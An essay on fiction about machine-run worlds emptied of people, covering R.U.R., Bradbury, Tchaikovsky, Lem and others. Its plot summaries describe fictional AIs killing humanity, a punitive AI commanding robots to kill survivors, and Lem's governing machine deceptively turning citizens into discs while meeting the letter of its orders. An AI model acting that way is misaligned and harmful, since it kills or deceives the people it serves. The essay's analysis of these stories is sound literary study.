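# Stories of AI-run utopias with no people in them

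## Stories of perfect machine-run worlds with nobody in them

In the epilogue of Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), a play about artificial workers, robots have ruled the earth for a year. They have dug a billion tons of coal, nine million spindles turn day and night, and the factories have run out of room for what they make. When a committee of robots reports this to Alquist, an old builder and the last human alive, he asks who it is all for.

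A *lifeless utopia* is a fictional world that is run by machines and materially perfect, but has nobody left to benefit. The main examples range from the work of the American writer John W. Campbell in 1934 to scenario fiction that AI forecasters published in 2025. The perfection matters as much as the absence of people. The power stations run, the shelves are full, and hunger and crime have stopped, so the world succeeds by most of the measures that people apply to a society. A reader who still thinks that something has gone wrong has to say what it is, whereas in a story about a bombed, empty city the answer is obvious. The stories therefore work as thought experiments about value, in which the author keeps the wealth, takes away the people, and leaves the reader to decide whether anything good remains.

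### Two neighbouring kinds of story

In the much better known story of the robot uprising, machines that people built as servants turn on them, as the ship's computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Such a story needs an enemy and a fight, and it usually ends once one side has won, so it rarely covers what the machines would do with the world afterwards. A lifeless utopia doesn't need an enemy. The machines may stay loyal to the end, and the people may have died of other causes or agreed to every step.

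In another familiar kind of story, people survive but are idle or dependent. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), they live underground in single rooms, with buttons for everything they want, including food, music, hot baths and conversation. They come to worship the Machine, though nobody understands the whole of it any longer, and when the apparatus that repairs it breaks down, the civilisation dies with it. Forster's air-ships come close to the lifeless utopia. They still fly to schedule, and many dock empty, because keeping the service up is easier than stopping it.

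In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947), the machines are kinder but the outcome is worse. Small black robots arrive in a quiet town under a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They read "harm" so widely that a man may not run his own firm and soon will not drive his own car. One robot tells a salesman that human enterprise "is no longer necessary". Kirkus Reviews wrote of *The Humanoids* that the robots end up forbidding anything dangerous, exciting or new. Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008) treats the same fear as comedy, with spaceship passengers who have grown too soft to walk while robots bring them drinks. The film also resembles Forster's story, which HiLoBooks serialised in 2015 and credited with predicting "a WALL-E-type dystopia". Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who have classified the hopes and fears that people attach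 to AI, would class much of this as obsolescence.

All three of these worlds still have people in them. Vashti, Forster's main character, gives lectures, grumbles about the size of her bed and believes that she is growing more spiritual. Her son Kuno thinks her life is a poor one and tells her so. In an empty world, there would be no life for them to argue about. People who have grown dependent on machines can also recover, which is impossible where nobody is left. Forster leaves survivors on the surface of the earth, and the passengers in *WALL-E* go home.

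### Three ways for a world to be empty

In the simplest version, the people have died out, left or been killed by the machines, and the machinery carries on. Such a story raises the question of what the world loses when it loses humanity, and the answer depends on who else is there. Philosophers use the term *moral patient* for a being whose welfare counts for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, so kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a bicycle wrongs at most its owner. In Čapek's play, Helena Glory visits the robot factory on behalf of a Humanity League that wants to protect the robots. Fabry, the chief engineer, agrees that a machine deserves proper treatment, but his reason is "I don't like damaged articles". Glory thinks the robots matter for their own sake, while Fabry sees them as equipment. If she is right, a world of thriving robots has lost humanity but still has inhabitants,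 which would answer Alquist's question.

In other stories, the streets are full of copies of people. A *simulacrum* is a copy of a person or a society that nobody can tell from the original by its behaviour. If a baker died in the night, for example, a replica could open the shop in the morning, greet the regulars by name, make his jokes and forget the orders he used to forget. The customers could not point to anything they had lost. Whether the baker had survived as the replica or had died and been replaced is a question about identity. Forster raises an early, milder form of this worry when Kuno tells his mother, over what would now be a video call, "I see something like you in this plate, but I do not see you." His mother is alive at the other end, however, and the picture loses too much of her expression to pass for her.

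The third possibility is a world of intelligent beings, none of whom experiences anything. *Phenomenal consciousness* means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. A smoke alarm and a man in the kitchen both react to smoke, but the man also smells it, and there is presumably nothing it is like to be the alarm. A *philosophical zombie* is an imagined being that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences. If it burns its hand on the stove, it yells, runs the cold tap and complains about the pain the next day, but it never feels any pain. A civilisation of zombies could write symphonies and settle other planets without anyone enjoying either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world without conscious beings as an uninhabited society. This possibility raises the questions of which beings are conscious and whether anything can matter where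 there is no consciousness.

If a copy has experiences of its own, somebody benefits from the world even if the original person does not. If it has none, the world contains neither the original person nor anyone else who could benefit.

They also differ in what evidence could settle them. A head count shows whether the people are gone. A perfect simulacrum or a zombie passes every test of behaviour by definition, so no such test can expose it. Čapek builds much of his first act on this difficulty. Sulla, the manager's typist, chats so naturally about steamers and the weather that Helena refuses to believe she is a robot. Minutes later Helena makes the opposite mistake and takes the human managers for robots. Sulla is not a true zombie, because a zombie would beg for its life as a person would. When asked whether she fears death, Sulla cannot tell, and she expects only that in the dissecting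 room she would "cease to move".

Domin, the manager, instead argues from the robots' anatomy. He says that the inside of a robot is neat and simple and that robots have no soul, and he offers to have Sulla cut open to prove that she is one. Dissection would prove that she came from a factory, but not whether she feels anything. Domin is also less credible because he sells robots for a living. His colleague Busman objects to giving them souls because it would raise the cost of production.

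### Samuel Butler's successors

The idea that machines might replace humanity is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, had read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after it came out. In June 1863 he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, under the name Cellarius. He asked what sort of creature would follow man as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". A *successor* is a machine or machine civilisation that people regard as taking humanity's place. Butler thought these successors would be better than us, free of envy, greed and guilty conscience. People would live under them as horses and dogs live under people, and would probably be more comfortable than they had been before.

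Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, much as a farmer looks after his stock, because they would need people to fuel them, mend them and build new ones. He saw that this argument would fail if machines stopped needing people. Machinery was already helping to make machinery, and he allowed that its "reproductive organs" might one day develop fully. He did not describe what would follow, so the letter stops just short of a world without people. He ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. Parts of the letter are jokes, such as a fertile union between two steam engines, but the argument about dependence holds without them.

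In the preface to his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler recalled that he had rewritten and enlarged the letter in 1865. The novel also contains a long invented treatise called "The Book of the Machines", whose imaginary writer warns that machines may become conscious even though they have little consciousness now. He argues that a mollusc "has not much consciousness" either, yet the animal kingdom went on to produce people, and machines are changing far faster than animals did. The argument is weak as a prediction, since machines can quickly become more capable without gaining any conscious experience, but it still has some force against someone who is certain that machines will never be conscious.

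Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace how Butler's account of the takeover changed between the letter and *Erewhon*. In the novel, the machines take over without conquest. People put money and labour into improving them because they think it is in their interest. The machines spread because people prefer material comfort, and human strength declines as the machines make it less important. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, which shows in the soft white bodies in *The Machine Stops*.

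Butler's successors are conscious and contented. George Eliot went further in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, published in 1879. She imagined machines holding silent debates on a planet where nothing is conscious any more, as in the zombie world. Taylor and Dorin discuss the chapter for its self-reproducing machines and the unemployment and human decline that come with them.

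### The working world of *R.U.R.*

Čapek wrote his play in 1920, and it opened in Prague the next year. Its robots are made of artificial flesh. Their designer, young Rossum, left out human traits that don't help with weaving or counting, such as feeling happy, playing the piano and liking walks. He reasoned that the best worker is the cheapest, and that the cheapest is the one with the fewest needs. In the first act, a robot sells for 150 dollars, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier, and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, including food. Busman expects all prices to fall to a tenth of their current level within five years. Domin promises that within ten years there will be no poverty or drudgery, and that everybody will live "only to perfect himself". Only Alquist objects, because he thinks there was some virtue in toil.

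Ten years later children have stopped being born. Helena, by now Domin's wife, believes this is because robots have made human labour unnecessary. Her explanation is closer to parable than to demography, but Čapek's world has begun to empty before any robot rebels. Helena burns the only two copies of the formula for making robots, hoping to close the factory. Dr. Gall, the company's physiologist, has already given in to her wish for robots that were more like people and altered a few hundred of them, and these lead the revolt. The robots kill everybody except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

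The robots have inherited a working world but cannot keep it going. Even the best of them last only about twenty years, eight million have died since the revolt, and without the formula the machines turn out "only shapeless clods". The robot leader Radius partly answers Alquist's question when he says the goods were for future generations, or "so we thought". The robots wanted heirs, as people do, and kept producing goods for them even though none would come. In Joseph E. Kelleam's story *Rust* (1939), the last robots also try to build more of their kind and fail.

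*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* is a borderline case of the lifeless utopia because an uprising empties the world and some of the robots are plainly more than tools by the end. Radius, for example, draws back when Alquist offers to dissect him. Čapek then abandons the empty world altogether. Two young robots laugh, protect each other and offer to die in each other's place, and Alquist sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. When G. B. Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others debated the play in London, Čapek complained that critics made too much of one device. He wrote that he had been "much more interested in men than in Robots". The nine million spindles are evidence for this, because the robots are only continuing what the company's managers started.

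Later writers emptied the world without a massacre, or gave a better reason for one, and the examples worth reading closely each use a different mechanism. Machines may go on serving owners who no longer exist, or a machine may remove people because they spoil the perfection it was built to produce. Copies may replace the people they resemble, or an intelligence that never had experiences may outcompete beings that do. Humanity may give way to machines that it regards as its heirs. An economy may grow until it has no use for human customers, or machines may breed human-like creatures to approve of whatever they do. More stories about robots massacring everyone would add little to these, because the mechanism determines which questions about value a writer can explore, and Čapek has already explored what remains after a massacre.

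## Machines that go on serving after their owners are gone

In Ray Bradbury's *August 2026: There Will Come Soft Rains* (1950), a nuclear blast has emptied a city, but one automated house is still running. At seven in the morning a clock sings that it is time to get up. The stove makes eight eggs, eight slices of toast, sixteen slices of bacon, two coffees and two glasses of milk, which is breakfast for two adults and two children. A voice from the kitchen ceiling announces the date, August 4, 2026, and the city, Allendale, California, then mentions a birthday, a wedding anniversary and the bills. The garage door opens, but nobody drives the car out. At half past eight an aluminium wedge scrapes the uneaten food into the sink, and later robot mice come out of the walls to clean the rooms.

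Bradbury doesn't reveal why the house is empty until ten o'clock, when the sun comes out over a city of rubble that glows at night. A nuclear blast has charred the west wall of the house, except for five patches of paint in the shapes of a man mowing a lawn, a woman bending to pick flowers, a boy who has just thrown a ball, a girl with her hands up to catch it, and the ball. Bradbury later said he wrote the story after seeing a photograph of a wall in Hiroshima with the shadows of the dead on it.

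The routine continues all day. The house sets out bridge tables, martinis and sandwiches on the patio, shows films of lions and giraffes on the nursery walls at the children's hour, fills a bath, and provides a lit cigar in the study. Bradbury compares the house to an altar with ten thousand attendants whose gods have gone away, while the ritual carries on "senselessly, uselessly".

The family dog is the only member of the household to come home. The front door recognises its whine and opens, and the dog, thin and covered in sores, runs upstairs yelping at each door. It then scratches at the kitchen door while the stove makes pancakes inside, but the door stays shut and the dog dies there. An hour later the robot mice detect decay and take the body to the incinerator. In his essay *August 2026*, the critic Welch D. Everman attributes the dog's condition to radiation sickness, so food might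 not have saved it. Even so, the house has no procedure for feeding a starving animal, although it has one for removing mud.

At ten that night the wind drives a bough through the kitchen window, and a bottle of cleaning solvent breaks over the stove and catches fire. The sprinklers hold the fire back until the reserve tank runs dry, because the house has been running baths and washing dishes for nobody for days. In the last minutes the stove makes breakfasts by the dozen while a voice reads poetry in the burning study. By dawn only one wall is standing, and a voice inside it repeats that today is August 5, 2026.

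### Teasdale's poem and the indifference of nature

An hour before the fire in Bradbury's story, a voice asks Mrs McClellan which poem she would like. She doesn't answer, so it picks one at random, "There Will Come Soft Rains" by her favourite poet, Sara Teasdale. The poem appeared in *Harper's* in July 1918, during the last year of the First World War. Its twelve lines describe swallows, frogs, robins and wild plum trees carrying on after a war. In the poem, none of them would mind "if mankind perished utterly", and spring would hardly notice. These lines contain the story's only mention of a war.

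Everman sees a parallel here between nature and technology, since both can go on without people and neither needs us to be what it is. AI StopWatch's LessWrong post *There Will Come Soft Rains* (2026) draws a similar lesson. The parallel holds for how the house runs but not for its purpose. A robin whistles for reasons of its own and loses nothing if people vanish, but everything the house does is meant for the McClellans, and a birthday reminder has no use without a family to hear it. Teasdale's birds don't care about us because they never belonged to us, while the house, which did belong to people, carries on only because its builders gave it no way to detect that the family had died.

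Bradbury also sets the house against the nature that Teasdale describes. If a sparrow brushes a window, the shade snaps up to drive it off, and the only wildlife allowed inside is in the nursery, among aluminium roaches and iron crickets. Nature is also harsher in his story than in her poem, where the robins come through the war unharmed. Bradbury's dog is dying when it arrives. It misses the people and looks for them behind every door, whereas Teasdale wrote of birds and trees and included no animal that had lived with people.

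### When August 4, 2026 arrived

Bradbury set the story on different dates in different versions. The one-page version in the May 6, 1950 issue of *Collier's* is set on April 28, 1985. *The Martian Chronicles*, the novel Bradbury put together from his Mars stories, came out within two days of that issue and uses August 4, 2026. For the 1997 edition he moved every date in the book forward by thirty-one years, so in new copies the house burns down in August 2057.

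Why Bradbury chose early August is guesswork. Everman notes that the date is almost exactly 81 years after the atomic bombing of Japan. The Brazilian magazine Veja, in *Visionário, Ray Bradbury narra em conto o fim do mundo*, says he wanted to evoke the bombing. The Russian news site Life.ru, in *Пророк или фантаст* (2026), credits the idea to literary scholars, but neither quotes him on it.

Accounts also differ on how long the house has been alone. Life.ru placed the war on August 4, while NPR's radio item *Today is the day after Ray Bradbury's post-apocalyptic world* (2026) placed it the day before. The story's details contradict both, because the dog has had time to waste away and the tank has been draining for "many quiet days". A contributor to *Today is August 4, 2026, in the city of Allendale, California*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, noted that in *The Martian Chronicles*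 nuclear war broke out more than twenty years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a living dog and fresh bacon. Bradbury had inserted a self-contained story into the novel's longer chronology without resolving the inconsistency.

Life.ru asked in a headline whether Bradbury was a prophet, and its item also included code words from a shortwave station known as Doomsday Radio. On August 5, NPR's hosts noted that humans were still here and replayed a 2004 interview in which Bradbury said he gave warnings and did not predict a cataclysm.

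Others compared the story to present-day household machines. In *Science-Fiction trifft auf Realität* (2026), a columnist for the German newspaper taz reviewed the year's clips of humanoid robots, including one called Helix 02 that tidies a living room down to the couch cushions. The columnist added that a household robot does much the same in a wasteland in a 1984 Soviet animated film of Bradbury's story. The LessWrong post, by a former English teacher who used to read the story with a class every year, compared the house's needless announcements to those of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. The teacher stressed that the house, for all its motherly rhymes, has nobody inside it. Weeks later, in Pleasanton Weekly's *Reflecting on our world on Ray Bradbury's famous date* (2026), a guest columnist asked whether progress means anything "if we leave the best parts of ourselves behind".

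### What Bradbury blames

The house in the story killed nobody, and the blast that killed its owners also scorched its wall, but a reader in 2026 can easily take the story as a warning about automated homes. Everman still criticizes the house, arguing that one technology made both it and the bomb possible and that the two differ only in degree. In his account, the house had already made its owners superfluous, and the bomb completed the process. He doesn't hold either machine responsible for the war. He thinks people are guilty of a crime of omission because they gave up their position as the dominant species.

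Some details support him. The McClellans had a machine to choose their poems and light their cigars, and their children watched a jungle on the nursery walls. But the silhouettes count against him, because they show the family outdoors, doing things for themselves. The man was mowing the lawn, although the house could cut the grass by remote control. Bradbury also never suggests that comfort led to the war, and he names no enemy, government or cause.

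The simpler reading is that people made the war and the house shows how clever they were. Jonathan Eller, a Bradbury scholar, told NPR that Bradbury wanted humanity to outgrow the dangers it creates for itself. If that is right, the story gives no reason to fear a smart house, though it does give reason to doubt that one is worth anything after its owners die.

### Robots that follow procedure in *Service Model*

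In *Service Model* (2024), a satirical novel by the British writer Adrian Tchaikovsky, machines do kill people, though they didn't start the collapse. Charles, a robot valet, discovers that he has killed his master with a shaving razor but can't remember doing it. He has to leave his name with the house, so he sets out as Uncharles to get repaired and find a new employer. Tchaikovsky traced the idea to a scene in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in which a space liner on a ruined planet keeps its passengers in suspension until it receives a delivery of lemon-scented paper napkins. When a visitor objects that the civilisation outside has ended, the ship replies that another will eventually arise and invent napkins.

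Uncharles passes through a series of institutions that work on the same logic. At Diagnostics, robots without human overseers cannot repair him and try to destroy him instead. Publishers Weekly's review of *Service Model* describes such repair facilities as scrap heaps in disguise. At the Central Library Archive, robots who live like monks preserve all human knowledge in a form that nobody could read. Robot armies scavenge parts to keep fighting, although the human soldiers have disappeared.

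Bradbury's house still does its job well, down to browning the toast. Tchaikovsky's institutions still follow their procedures but no longer produce the intended results, partly because they have no users to complain. A single reader at the Archive would have found out on the first day that the books made no sense. Users help keep a service working properly, so a service that loses them may get worse as well as become pointless.

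Some people survive, and the Conservation Farm Project holds nearly 14,000 of them underground, according to the plot summary on SuperSummary, a study-guide site. They commute through tunnels with artificial rain, perform meaningless tasks and live on fungal crops, in the name of preserving the working life of the past. Amazing Stories' *Hugo Novel Ballot Review* calls the Farm a horribly oppressive sort of prison and puts "volunteers" in quotation marks. Doctor Washburn, the administrator, keeps art and good food for himself, hires the robot Uncharles and insists that it call him "Master". Like Bradbury's machines, the people on the Farm repeat a daily routine that is no use to anyone.

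Uncharles eventually learns what happened from a computer program that calls itself God and used to run the justice system. Automation put people out of work, and society collapsed because it failed to provide for them, not because robots rose up. God, whose designers had made it punitive, then took control of other robots and used them to kill many of the survivors, including Charles's master.

Reviewers disagree about why society collapsed in Tchaikovsky's *Service Model*. According to Library Journal's review, people had grown too dependent on robots. Dawn's reviewer blames greed, because the rich shut themselves away in manors with unquestioning robots while floods, plagues and famines killed millions outside. In a Nautilus interview, *What We Misunderstand About Robots*, Tchaikovsky denied that society fell because the robots were there. He said he had set the book up to look like a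 tale of overreliance on technology, but hoped readers would come away thinking about priorities, such as whether to punish the guilty or protect the innocent.

The plot supports his main point, since a society that looked after its unemployed could have kept its robots. But the robots matter more than his answer allows, because they took the jobs in the first place and God could not have acted physically without them.

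### The last employee

*Human Resources* (Tchaikovsky, 2025) is set some years before the novel, when people are still losing their jobs. Tim Stock, who is twenty-three and officially a trainee, runs the human resources department of an investment firm, Holring and Baselard, and spends his days dismissing people whom software has replaced. Many of the firm's robots are "human-facing", meaning they have faces, voices or bodies to make them easy for people to deal with, but they now deal mostly with each other. At the annual meetings, robots put their data into human language for the shareholders' robots, which turn it back into data and then into human language again for their owners. Most of the firm's clients are automated funds. The story "A Disneyland Without Children" extends this loop of machines dealing with machines to a whole economy.

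Stock finds the work distressing and admits it to his training program, which turns out to be a robot and reports him. The firm offers him counselling, but only from robot therapists. He goes to a human resources convention to meet colleagues and finds thirty chairs and nobody else there. While he is away, the firm automatically dismisses the rest of the staff to spare him the stress. He forces his way into the managing director's office and finds it covered in dust, because the firm let the director go three weeks earlier as an inefficiency.

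Selma, the director's robot secretary, confirms that Stock is the only human employee at Holring and Baselard. Stock wonders whether his name fell off a list, or whether he is still there because he can't fire himself. Selma asks him, "Without you, what is the point of us, Mr Stock?", and explains that the firm's other components need a human to observe them at work.

Selma's question is close to Bradbury's point about the altar, but the firm still keeps one person, Stock, who meets the requirement just by being in the building. None of the trading is for his benefit, and the firm has taken away the company of other people, which was what he liked about his job. One reader asked in the comments under the story why he couldn't do his observing from Cancun or Switzerland. Selma's answer would allow that, but it doesn't require the firm to care whether he enjoys himself.

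### Does a service need someone to serve?

The three works share the argument that a service is worth having because of what it does for somebody. If that person is gone, the machine may cook the eggs as well as before, but they no longer do anyone any good, so even a perfect performance can be worth nothing.

A service can be valuable while nobody is using it, but only if there is a real chance that somebody will. A fire station that gets no calls all year is still worth its cost, because somebody might call. The same defence could be made of Adams's liner and its napkins. It fails in Allendale, where the McClellans are dead and only their outlines remain in paint. The robots in *R.U.R.* made a similar mistake when they stocked warehouses for descendants they could not have. In each case the machines lack information that they would not gain by doing the work better.

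The dog complicates the argument. Allendale wasn't quite empty, since foxes, cats and birds came to the house, and the dog was a moral patient in plain need of help. The house would have been useful that day if it had let the dog into the kitchen. A more flexible machine might have found someone new to serve, so the waste has two causes, the death of the family and a design that fed no one else.

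Washburn and Stock show that having a recipient isn't enough to make service worthwhile. Washburn gets excellent service from Uncharles while thousands of people under him eat fungus, and a better valet wouldn't help them. Stock is a recipient in name only. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that service is worthless without a beneficiary, and leaves open whether having one makes it good.

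The argument also covers only services, and a world contains other things. The fire in Bradbury's story burns paintings by Picasso and Matisse when it reaches the upper floor. Many readers will feel that this is a loss, even though nobody was left to look at them. These readers may be imagining themselves in the hallway, which puts a viewer back in the house. Or a painting may have some worth of its own, in which case a world without people could still contain something of value, though this would not include the breakfasts the house makes.

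The servant might also count as somebody. Bradbury describes his house as screaming and dying, but its stove just makes breakfasts faster as it burns, which is hardly a response to its situation. Uncharles is a better candidate, although he keeps denying that he has any self-awareness. Tchaikovsky thought of him as a creature of instructions and task queues, and the notes to Skiffy and Fanty's podcast interview *783. Adrian Tchaikovsky (a.k.a. The Strange Programmer)* mention "life as a robot that isn't sentient". The Wonk, who travels with Uncharles, believes that he has free will, but Publishers Weekly noted that her search for a robot that thinks for itself mostly disappoints her. The interviewer at Nautilus, however, told Tchaikovsky that Uncharles's subjectivity felt real. Near the end, when God orders Uncharles to kill the Wonk, he refuses and persuades other robots to disobey as well.

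None of this settles whether Uncharles has feelings. A valet built to be modest would deny having them either way, and a refusal may only mean that one rule has overridden another. The novel is also told from his point of view, and it is hard to follow a character for more than three hundred pages without crediting him with hopes and worries.

If Uncharles is conscious, his work might matter to him even with no one to receive it. But when God offers him a post as valet in a manor that turns out to be an empty bunker, he declines. If the duties alone could satisfy him, he would have stayed to lay out clothes for nobody. He wants to be useful, and for that he needs someone to serve. A conscious Uncharles could also have interests unrelated to service, such as staying intact or keeping the Wonk's company. Those interests would matter even if nobody ever needed a valet again, and whether or not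 robots like him made worthy heirs to humanity.

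## Worlds made perfect by removing the people

A war killed the owners of Bradbury's house, but in the "Twenty-fourth Voyage" of Ijon Tichy, a comic tale of 1954 by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, a machine removes the people as part of the job they gave it. Tichy is a space traveller in the tradition of Baron Munchausen, and his adventures appear in Lem's *Diarios de las estrellas* (1979), the Spanish edition of *The Star Diaries*. On an unknown planet he finds the ground covered with hard, shiny discs, at most half a metre across, arranged in long rows that form geometric figures. Three fine cities stand empty, with no trace of war or natural disaster. At the foot of a glittering palace, a few inhabitants are admiring themselves in diamond mirrors. They each have ten eyes and a mouth in the middle of the forehead. One of them tells Tichy what happened.

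They are the Indiots, or "Phools" in English. Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy* also gives "Phools" as an alternative title for the story. Indiot society had three classes: priests, factory owners and workers. For centuries its inventors built machines that let a few men do the work of a hundred, and everyone was pleased. Then one inventor built New Machines that needed no workers. The workers lost their wages and began to starve. The factories turned out cheap, excellent goods, but their former buyers had no money, so the unsold stock piled up until it burst out of the warehouses.

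Tichy asks who got the profits and learns that the owners did. When he suggests that the Indiots could have made the factories common property, his informant shuts all ten eyes in horror. The planet's highest law, the principle of free civic initiative, forbids anyone to force a citizen to do something, or even to suggest it to him against his wishes. The owners wished to keep their factories, and the law protected whatever citizens did with their property. Because it did not guarantee them any property, the workers could die without their legal freedom being violated.

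The ruling council of priests and owners debated the crisis for a year. One member wanted to strip the inventor of his laurel crown and nine of his eyes. The council spent four months debating whether he had broken the law, until a fire destroyed the minutes and no member could remember which side he had taken. The owners refused to give up the New Machines, which were cheaper and faster than workers. A bill to share part of the profits with the workers failed because the archpriest Nolab warned that handouts would degrade their souls. Armed guards were already holding back the crowds when the council asked the inventor to build a machine that would govern in its place.

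### The order and its legal limits

The council required the machine to be logical, objective and free of sentiment. It could not give citizens orders or forbid them anything. It could change the conditions of their lives only by proposing a range of possibilities from which they could choose freely. The inventor said this described how the machine should act, and asked what it was for. The council answered that disorder was spreading, and that the machine should establish supreme legality and "Orden Perfecto y Absoluto", perfect and absolute order. Before he left, one of the owners added that its actions should also give people pleasant sensations and satisfy the most refined taste.

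At first the owners are delighted, because small black automata waddle across the planet and politely buy the unsold goods at full price. They dress in brocade, grease their axles with beauty cream, smoke tobacco and shed synthetic tears over the sad parts of novels. Within a week the warehouses are empty, but the workers are as hungry as before.

Next the machine builds a Rainbow Palace out of marble, rock crystal, gold and jasper. It announces that on the first of the month any Indiot, of any rank, may go in if he wishes and enjoy what is inside. Bands play, and the automata carry round trays of food and drink. For fifteen days millions stream in, the inventor among the first, and nobody comes out. When only a few hundred people are left on the steps, someone screams that the palace is a trap. They all run, and the machine lets them go. The next night some workers creep back and see the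 rear wall open. A mass of discs falls out, and the automata arrange them in the fields. The council summons the inventor, but his son comes instead, rolling a disc, and tells them it is his father.

The council members have survived because they disliked mixing with common people. They march to the machine and accuse it of breaking the law. It replies that they asked for order but are disorderly themselves. They have limbs sticking out all over, some are tall and others short, and they stop to look at flowers and clouds or wander about the woods for no reason. The machine says it has given their compatriots solid, beautiful and durable bodies and arranged these in perfectly regular patterns. It adds that it forced nobody, since anyone who didn't want to enter the palace stayed outside. The members confer and decide that the machine has kept to the law. They also notice that it has rid them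 of many dangerous workers.

The machine then makes another offer, that any Indiot who wants a neighbour, brother or friend to become a disc need only tell the automata, and they will take that person to the palace. The owners and priests go home terrified that somebody who dislikes them will call the automata, and decide that their only protection is to call first. In a single night children send away their parents, grandparents send away their grandchildren, and thousands of people become discs. At noon the machine stops because it has run out of designs. When Tichy arrives, the survivors have been waiting for two days. The doors open while he is talking to them, and they run up the steps and disappear inside.

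### Why the discs satisfy the order

The council mainly wanted hungry workers to stop shouting and respect property, but it asked for perfect and absolute order and never defined the word. If order means regularity of shape and position, identical discs in a pattern have more of it than living people ever could. People can live with moderate regularity, such as a street grid, but maximum regularity rules them out because living things grow and move about.

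The legal limits don't prevent this outcome because they restrict the machine's methods but don't require that the Indiots still be alive at the end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that leaving out one part of what people value can ruin the result. In Lem's story, the Indiots left out nearly everything they wanted order for.

Even so, the machine's legal defence is weaker than the council admits. The machine was supposed to show citizens a range of possibilities, but it offered only one and hid the contents. People who went in expecting a treat had not agreed to become discs. The offer about neighbours is worse, because the people the automata collect have chosen nothing. The owner's remark about taste creates another difficulty, because he wanted the machine to please people, and nobody will be left to please once the last Indiot has become a disc. The machine suggests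 that the Indiots' god may enjoy the finished planet, and asks whether someone could bring him to the palace too.

The council could therefore have used the existing wording to object to the palace, but it chose not to while most of the victims were workers. The publisher's description of the English edition on Bookmate has the inhabitants "docilely cooperating in their own destruction", which fits the owners and priests better than the workers, whom the machine deceived. A more carefully worded order would have helped the Indiots, but they also needed rulers who cared whether the workers lived.

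### What Lem was satirising in 1954

The story came out in a Polish literary weekly around New Year 1954, less than a year after Stalin's death, and then in a book, *Sezam i inne opowiadania*. According to Wołk's *Nie być Indiotą. O „Dziennikach gwiazdowych” Stanisława Lema* (2017), three censors read the book and raised no objections. They saw it almost entirely as criticism of capitalism, particularly in the United States, and classed it as reading for young people.

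Wołk finds this astonishing. He hears communist propaganda in the talk of perfect order and in the remaking of citizens, which recalls the "new man" the party promised to create. He recognises the terror of the period and its encouragement of informers in the offer about neighbours. He also connects the Rainbow Palace, with its heaps of marble and granite, to the Palace of Culture and Science, then being built in Warsaw. The initials of the machine's Polish title, which means roughly Voluntary Universaliser of Absolute Order, spell *dupa*, a vulgar Polish word for the backside.

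But the censors had some grounds for their reading. In the first half of the story, the villains are factory owners who would rather let people starve than share their profits, and Tichy himself proposes common ownership. The second half, with its grand building and relatives who denounce each other overnight, looks much more like Stalinism. The two halves fit together because both show rulers who care more about a principle than about the people they rule. The owners let workers die for the sake of free initiative, and the machine turns everyone into discs for the sake of order. The last Indiot to speak is still praising the planet's supreme freedom when the palace doors open.

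Lem wrote more solemnly about perfect societies in two novels published in the same years, *The Astronauts* and *The Magellan Nebula*. Jarzębski (1977), in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*, describes them as visions in which a just order must triumph and everyone lives in kindness and plenty. He thinks Lem covertly disputes their grand tone in the Tichy stories. The earthly paradises in Lem's later fiction have something wrong with them. In *Return from the Stars* (1961), a compulsory procedure removes children's aggression but also their ability to take risks. According to the summary of another Jarzębski essay in *Article Abstracts on Stanislaw Lem* (1986), Tichy takes part in attempts to create a perfect universe in later voyages and discovers that error is a necessary part of things.

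### Cities that nobody is good enough to live in

In *Strength of Stones* (1981), a novel by the American writer Greg Bear, settlers on a distant planet have built cities that run without human labour and can move from place to place. The cities come to judge their inhabitants unworthy by a standard of moral and religious purity, and drive them all out. The exiles' descendants live in the wilderness and think of the cities as an Eden. Some have stopped hoping to be let back in and try to plunder the cities instead.

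A whole population could fail such a test without being unusually wicked. If each resident has a one in a hundred chance of committing a serious offence in any given year, about half will commit one within seventy years. If the city judges the community as a whole, it will find fault much sooner, because a thousand such residents will commit about ten offences a year. A city that never forgives or overlooks an offence will eventually have grounds to expel everyone.

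Human communities with equally strict ideals have lasted for centuries, partly because they enforce those ideals less strictly. They hear confessions, accept apologies and sometimes overlook offences. They also need members to farm the land and raise children, so they can't expel everyone. An automated city that can clean, repair and defend itself doesn't need residents. Expelling them worsens nothing that the city measures, and it then passes its own test of purity because nobody is left to sin.

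Yet Bear's cities, which still keep the standard by which they judge people, are failing, probably because they were built to shelter a population and have no lasting purpose without one. Loss of purpose can lead to mechanical trouble because a city without residents, like Tchaikovsky's library without readers, has nobody to notice what has gone wrong.

One city does allow a human to live inside it. To have anyone to look after, it has to relax its demand for faultless residents. Bear's exiles are also alive, so their situation is much less final than that of the Indiots. The cities are empty utopias, but people still live on the planet, and a city that changed its mind could open its gates to them.

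### The last witness in *After World*

In Urbanski's *After World* (2023), people disappear for the sake of the environment, a cause many readers support. As environmental collapse accelerates, humanity asks an artificial intelligence for a solution, and it answers that humans should be removed from the ecosystem. A virus sterilises the population, and a Digital Human Archive Project records people's lives in preparation for Maia, a virtual world meant to be humanity's new home. The project has archived 12,000,203,891 people. The only one left is Sen Anon, an eighteen-year-old living alone in a dead man's cabin in upstate New York.

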